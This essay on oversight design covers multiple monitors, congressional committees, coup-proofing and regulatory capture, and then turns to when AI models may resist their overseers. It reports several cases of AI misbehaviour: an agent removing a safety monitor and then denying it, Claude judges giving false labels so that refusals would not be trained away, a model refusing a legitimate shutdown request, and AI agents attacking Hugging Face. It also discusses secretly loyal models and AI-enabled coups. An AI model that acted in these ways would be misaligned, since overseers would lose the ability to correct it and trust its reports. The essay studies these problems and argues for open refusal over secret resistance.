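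A developer can measure how much a second monitor adds by planting known faults and counting how many get past both. Testing each monitor separately does not show this, because two monitors that each catch 90 per cent of the faults could together miss anywhere from none to 10 per cent of them.

### More committees, less control

The 9/11 Commission recommended that each chamber of the US Congress choose one committee to oversee homeland security. Instead, 108 committees and subcommittees came to share the job.

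There are good arguments for having several committees oversee an agency. One committee may find what another missed, and a committee that can investigate or cut a budget on its own does not need to persuade the rest. But new legislation requires committees to agree, and an agency can look for a friendly committee to protect it. Each committee may also leave the work to others. Suppose an investigation would take 10 units of effort from one committee and produce a benefit worth 6 units to each of five committees. No committee will start one, although together they would gain 30.

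Clinton, Lewis and Selin, in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, tested these arguments by surveying federal executives, the people under oversight, in 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and the president was a Republican. Nearly 2,000 executives from 128 agencies and bureaus rated how much influence the White House, congressional committees and others had over policy decisions in their agency. Clinton and colleagues subtracted each executive's rating of Congress from their rating of the White House, which gave a scale from −4, where Congress dominates completely, to +4, where the White House does.

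Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees were involved, both between agencies and among executives within the same agency. Agencies with urgent or controversial work may attract both more committees and more attention from the president, which could explain the pattern between agencies. Comparing executives within the same agency reduces this problem but does not remove it, since they can run very different programmes.

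The survey measures what executives believed, and only a third of those asked responded. But their beliefs matter even if they were wrong, because an executive who thinks a committee cannot act has little reason to obey it. The result also concerns the relative influence of Congress and the president, so it does not show that agencies with many committees escaped oversight. The president may have gained the influence that Congress lost.

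Members of Congress have reason to keep the system even if Congress as a whole loses control, because a seat on a committee that handles a popular subject lets them take public positions and win votes. A principal that adds overseers should therefore decide which one must act when they disagree or all wait for each other.

### Armies and their rivals

Rulers who fear a coup often create a force outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The ruler is the principal, and the new force watches the army on the ruler's behalf, whether or not the public wants the ruler to stay in power.

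In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have several rival armed forces. One possible reason is that plotters find it harder to coordinate with several forces. De Bruin's sixteen case studies give more support to a second explanation, that some soldiers have a reason to fight back. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains that members of a rival force can expect a new regime to disband them or reduce their status. An overseer with nothing to lose if the overseen party wins has less reason to resist it.

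However, counterbalancing does not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of one in the following year. De Bruin attributes the increase to resentment in the army. New militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of an attempt, but new presidential guards and militarised police showed no clear effect. She acknowledges that the cause could run the other way, because rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create a new force.

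Suppose a rival force cuts the chance that a coup attempt succeeds from 50 to 30 per cent. The ruler is still worse off if the number of attempts rises by more than two thirds. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, similarly concludes that such measures give rulers more time but don't remove the general risk of a coup.

Keeping several security forces may harm the public more than the ruler. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin describes her data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and concludes that having several forces makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war. Few coup attempts end in civil war, but the soldiers who resist a coup can also prolong the fighting. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, and another attempt in 1965 that escalated into civil war.

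### A seat for the public

Adding another regulator may not help if both depend on the industry for information. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes how a firm can capture a regulator without bribes. A government pays a regulator to produce a study of a firm's costs. The firm offers the regulator a free but less accurate study. The regulator passes it on and saves the cost of producing its own, while the firm earns more because the government knows less.

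They give the example of the US workplace safety agency, which relied on an estimate by industry consultants when it regulated the chemical vinyl chloride in 1974. The consultants estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion, but it actually cost between $228 million and $278 million. In Sweden, the electricity regulator endorsed the industry association's scheme for compensating customers after power cuts. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator's proposal drew on the industry scheme's structure and amounts.

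A second regulator with an equally small budget would be tempted to use the same study. Agrell and Gautier mention work by Austen-Smith and Wright in which competition between interest groups can limit how much each group distorts the information it supplies.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a public-interest group should see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. At the solvent plant, a residents' association could read the inspector's report on the valve and sue if the inspector dropped the case. Management would then gain little by winning over the inspector alone.

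Management could also try to win over the association. Suppose the leak would cost residents 150 and the repair would cost the plant 100. Compensating all the residents would cost management more than the repair, but it might win over their leader with a job worth 30. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the seat, so that residents can replace a group that stops representing them. This works only if the residents or a rival group can see what the leader agreed to. Competition could also reward groups for being stubborn, and a group that refuses every settlement may block a sensible repair plan.

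A group can fail to represent the public even if it hasn't been captured. If the workers' union got the seat at the solvent plant, union members might prefer a leaking valve to a closed plant. The government would need to choose a group whose members suffer from the leak and do not depend on the plant for their income.

Most designs in this section protect the information and judgement that an oversight decision depends on. A rival security force is the only one that also gives the principal someone else to carry out the decision if others refuse.

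| Design | Ally it works against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random external audits | An inspector who sells silence | The overseen party wins over the outside auditor |
| Two inspectors who can expose each other | An inspector who sells silence, where no honest outsider is available | The inspectors talk or expect to work together again |
| Evidence divided between officials | An official who could otherwise hide all the proof | The officials compare notes before dealing with the firm |
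| AI monitors from different developers | A monitor that protects a model or behaviour it favours | The monitors share errors or rely on the same misleading evidence |
| Several legislative committees | A committee that sides with the agency | The committees block each other or leave the work to others |
| A rival security force | Soldiers who would support a coup | The army resents the new force, or the two fight a civil war |
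| A public-interest group beside the regulator | A regulator who makes private deals or relies on the industry's figures | The firm wins over the group's leaders |

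## When resisting an overseer is justified

Designs like these make an overseer harder to defeat, which is good only when the overseer is in the right. If the inspector starts closing plants whose owners criticise the minister, a contractor who refuses to lock the gate is protecting the residents. When no coalition can stop an overseer, people can't correct its abuses by refusing to cooperate.

### Coups that need few people

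Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They fear that a head of state or the leader of an AI company could use AI to take control of a country. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, and sometimes enough of them do to make the attempt fail.
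3. AI systems will become able to do most of their work.
4. Those systems will obey whoever controls them.
5. Nothing else will replace the check that disappears.

A coup attempt in Germany supports the first two premises but also shows how refusal can help a coup. In March 1920 the elected government ordered a naval brigade to disband. The brigade refused and marched into Berlin, where Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, declared himself chancellor. Many civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Trade unions and Social Democratic leaders called a general strike that shut down much of the city, and Kapp gave up after four days.

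But another refusal had helped Kapp get into Berlin. When the defence minister asked the army's senior officers to defend the government, most would not let soldiers fire on other soldiers. A few weeks later, army units were shooting at armed workers in the Ruhr, where the strike against Kapp had grown into an uprising.

Refusal is also an unreliable check. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Their count leaves out coups that plotters never attempted because they expected too many people to refuse, so it probably understates how many coups refusal prevents.

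In a hypothetical coup plot, 20 people must take part, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal stops the plot. It succeeds about 12 per cent of the time. If obedient AI systems take over 15 of the jobs, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If the AI systems always refuse to take part in a coup, and the plotter cannot find people to replace them, it never succeeds. AI labour could therefore make refusal a weaker or stronger check on coups, depending on whether the systems obey the plotter.

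AI can already do some of the work that would otherwise require people. About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face without any human hackers. The clerks and bank officials who refused to help Kapp did office work that AI could probably take over sooner than it could replace train drivers or soldiers sent to arrest a parliament.

It is less certain whether AI systems will obey. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders could train models to be loyal to them, openly or in secret. Today's models sometimes refuse orders, but not always the ones they should. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused a legitimate request to help shut down another model. A plotter who replaces people with AI also has fewer people left to check the AI, so a system with its own goals might end up with power instead of the plotter.

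The last premise depends partly on who else has capable AI. Courts and elections might still stop a plotter, but they need people to enforce their decisions. If a parliament, a rival company or the public has systems as good as the plotter's, it can use them to detect and resist the plot. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat exclusive access to the most capable systems as a danger in itself.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

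Anthropic has tried to preserve the check by asking its models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. It made this request in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Like Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic argued that such seizures have needed many people's help and that AI could remove that need. Claude should judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering how the person is gaining it, whether courts, elections or other checks will still apply, and whether the person is acting openly.

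In the same document, Anthropic asked Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI or help other AIs, including copies of Claude, do so. Anthropic wants Claude to put this kind of safety above even ethics for now, because a model may have flawed values or mistaken beliefs and people must be able to correct it.

These requests are compatible even if Anthropic's own leaders are the plotters, because refusing a task is different from preventing others from doing it. Claude may decline to help and explain why. If it has strong evidence of extreme misconduct by Anthropic, it should stop helping altogether. Even then, Anthropic does not want it to lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining.

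A plotter in control of Anthropic could therefore retrain Claude to obey, and Claude would not try to stop the retraining. But the plotter would need engineers to do it, and they could refuse or tell someone. The check on the plotter would then depend on perhaps a few dozen people at one company instead of thousands of soldiers and officials. If AI agents did most of the engineering, it would depend on even fewer people, although agents that followed the constitution would also decline to help.

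A plotter might also avoid the problem by using a different model. Anthropic says the constitution is for its general-access models and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

### OpenAI's revised rules

In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and made its requirements on oversight more explicit. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). OpenAI asks its models to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down. The models must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. The requirements also cover human control of future models. No instruction in a conversation can override the principle, because OpenAI put it at the highest level of the Spec.

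日本時事新聞 mentions no separate ban on collusion in the revision, but the ban on indirect evasion should cover much of it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also points to a new note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating. An agent that may not switch off its own monitor therefore may not ask another agent to do it.

To prevent seizures of power, OpenAI relies on "red lines" that Mowshowitz found unchanged from the previous version. In an earlier edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. The company makes these promises about all its models. Anthropic's request is more specific because it covers what the model should do if the company breaks such a promise.

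OpenAI's 2025 rules contained a basis for refusal. If two of the highest-level principles conflicted, the model should default to doing nothing. But the highest-level rules come only from the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets.

Both companies have also limited what a model may do about wrongdoing it discovers. In 2025 OpenAI told its models not to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. In January 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because it did not yet trust Claude's judgement enough. Under OpenAI's revision, a model that notices dangerous or hidden behaviour, or disagrees with an authorised decision, should raise this through a legitimate channel if one exists. The agents that attacked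 Hugging Face saw no channel and did not look for one, so a developer that wants reports has to provide a channel and make sure its agents know about it.

Published rules show how a developer wants a model to behave, but the model may behave differently. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

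### Refusing openly and resisting in secret

When one party refuses openly, the overseer can still explain the order, change it or give the job to someone else. If several parties resist in secret, the overseer may not know that anything has gone wrong, and the principal loses the chance to decide who was right.

Open refusal by many people falls between these. A general strike is easy to see but can leave the overseer unable to carry out its decision. The strikers then decide the outcome, so they need a stronger justification than one contractor who refuses to drain a tank.

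A single AI model can cause something like a general strike without its copies coordinating. If a government runs its tax office, courts and payments on copies of one model, and the model judges an order illegitimate, every copy may refuse at once. That would be welcome during a coup like the Kapp Putsch, but a mistaken refusal would be just as widespread. A government could reduce this risk by using several models, though a plotter could then look for the most obedient one.

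Mistakes are likely because illegitimate orders are rare. For example, a model might receive a million orders, of which ten belong to a plot. If it recognises nine of the ten and wrongly suspects one in a thousand of the rest, it has nine correct suspicions and about 1,000 false ones. Openly refusing the suspected orders would annoy about 1,000 innocent people, who would take their work elsewhere, while secretly sabotaging them would damage about 1,000 innocent projects without anyone knowing the cause.

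Better judgement would change when a model is justified in resisting its overseer, but a developer first needs evidence that the model's judgement has improved. A model that refuses openly provides that evidence because people can check each refusal, which they can't do if it resists in secret.

### Four tests for resistance

The difference between Kapp's opponents and the generals who would not fight him suggests four tests of whether resistance is legitimate.

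The first test is whether the people resisting tell the principal what they are doing and why. They do not always owe the overseer the same openness. For example, a worker who reports a corrupt inspector to the ministry can reasonably hide the report from the inspector.

Resisters should use recognised channels, such as a court, a board or a regulator, before they try to block a decision themselves. This applies only if the channel can act in time and the overseer does not control it.

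Those who resist an overseer may be wrong, so they should let someone independent judge the dispute and accept the result, even if it goes against them. Otherwise, they are replacing one unaccountable decision with another.

The last test is standing, meaning a good claim to be the one who resists. People ordered to do something have a strong claim to refuse, and people who would be harmed by a decision have a claim to object. Standing is weaker if the resisters mainly want to protect their money or position, as may have been true of many OpenAI staff in 2023.

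The civil servants who refused to work for Kapp did well by these tests. They refused openly, Kapp had ordered them to do the work themselves, and they could still answer to an elected government. Voters judged that government in June 1920, and its coalition lost its majority. The generals also refused openly and had been asked to act themselves, but they would not accept the decision of the government entitled to command them.

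Resisters can pass all four tests and still be wrong about the decision itself. A contractor can refuse openly, appeal and accept the outcome, yet be wrong about the valve. The tests limit the damage from such mistakes by keeping them visible and leaving the final decision to someone else.

A requirement to resist openly and through the courts can be too strict. People who hid refugees from a murderous government could not be open about it, and no court would have helped them. Secrecy can be justified when the principal has no safe way to hear the truth and waiting would cause grave, irreversible harm. But people with much weaker reasons may believe they are in the same position.

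### Three hard cases

An overseer may give an illegal order. For example, the head of an AI company might tell a few engineers to train its next model to be secretly loyal to the head, and to turn off the logs that would reveal this. The company's charter and the law both forbid this plan. The engineers would use AI agents for much of the work.

The engineers should refuse and inform the board or a regulator. They may first talk privately and hide their plans from the head, who could destroy the evidence. Their secrecy ends with a report to people entitled to judge the matter, so it passes the test of openness. If they kept the plot secret and quietly ruined the training run, the head would stay in charge and could try again.

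The agents should also refuse, but their explanation might reach only the people who gave the order. The company could prevent this by having a copy of every such refusal sent to an outside auditor. Otherwise, their refusal may achieve little if all the engineers cooperate.

Secret sabotage by the agents might then be the only way to stop the plot. Allowing it is still a bad general rule for current models, because an agent judges from the text in front of it and may be unable to tell a real plot from a test, a misunderstanding or a forged message. Forbidding sabotage does mean that the head may succeed in a case where sabotage would have been right.

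An inspector lawfully orders contractors to drain a tank at a solvent plant. The contractors think draining it will burst its corroded valve. They also work for the plant most of the year and will lose income if it closes.

The crew has strong standing to refuse this job, because it could injure them and they know the equipment. But their interest in keeping the plant open makes their judgement less reliable, so they should ask an independent engineer to check the valve that day. If the engineer says the tank is safe to drain, they should drain it or let another crew do so.

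The contractors would need a different justification to strike against the closure. The risk from the valve is a reason to empty the tank in another way, but it gives them no special right to decide whether the plant stays open. If they reject every safe method the engineer suggests, they are probably objecting to the closure itself.

In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, several Claude judges with a sympathetic motive mislabelled another model's refusals when an honest label would have helped the developer train them away. Some of those refusals concerned mass surveillance.

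Many people would agree that a model should refuse to help with mass surveillance. A judge that objected could have openly declined to label the transcript. A false label hides the disagreement from the developer and corrupts the evidence reviewers would need, so it fails the tests of openness and review whatever the judge's motive.

Developers who want AI judges to object honestly should give them a way to object and make sure somebody reads the objections. A developer that simply replaces every judge that declines will end up with judges that agree with it or hide their disagreement.

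### When people claim the exception in bad faith

Anyone who wants to defeat an overseer can claim that the overseer is illegitimate. Kapp presented himself as Germany's rescuer when he tried to overthrow its government in 1920. In 2023, OpenAI employees reportedly heard the dismissal of their chief executive called an "evil coup", although the board had the legal power to dismiss him. A rule that allows resistance to illegitimate overseers could therefore help the people oversight is meant to restrain.

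This is a good reason not to let the resisters judge their own case. The four tests make false claims less useful, because the people making them must reveal themselves and submit to someone else's decision, but they may still gain from the delay. If a false objection saves a plant 20 while it waits for a ruling, a penalty of 30 will deter it if the reviewer recognises bad faith 80 per cent of the time, since the expected penalty is 24. If the reviewer also wrongly penalises one honest objector in ten, honest objectors expect to lose 3, which might be enough to silence a worker with little to gain from speaking up.

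Penalties make less sense for AI models, and a model can also be deceived by someone acting in bad faith. A user who wants it to disobey its developer can invent a story about the developer committing crimes. In 2025 OpenAI told its models not to reinterpret higher-level rules because of moral arguments in a message, including claims that thousands of people will die unless the model acts. Limiting models to open refusal also helps, because a user who tricks a model into refusing gains much less than one who tricks it into sabotage.

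Forbidding all resistance would still leave the problem of bad faith, because overseers can act in bad faith too, and a dishonest one would especially want such a ban. The choice therefore depends on which mistakes are easier to correct. A developer can retrain or replace a model that openly refuses a legitimate order, but if obedient models help someone seize power, there may be nobody left who can reverse the seizure.

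There is a strong case for allowing open refusal, even if some refusals are mistaken or dishonest. Secret resistance by current models is hard to justify, because a developer could not tell whether a model was protecting the public or itself.

This arrangement still depends on who can change the rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, but criticises it for leaving open who is in charge of amendments. A writer who spent four years on the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Facebook and Instagram, warns in the board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that early idealism about such documents is unlikely to last. A plotter with the power to amend the constitution could delete the request to refuse and train a model that has no objection. Outside auditors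 could make this harder to hide if they had a record of every change and could test whether each new model still refused.
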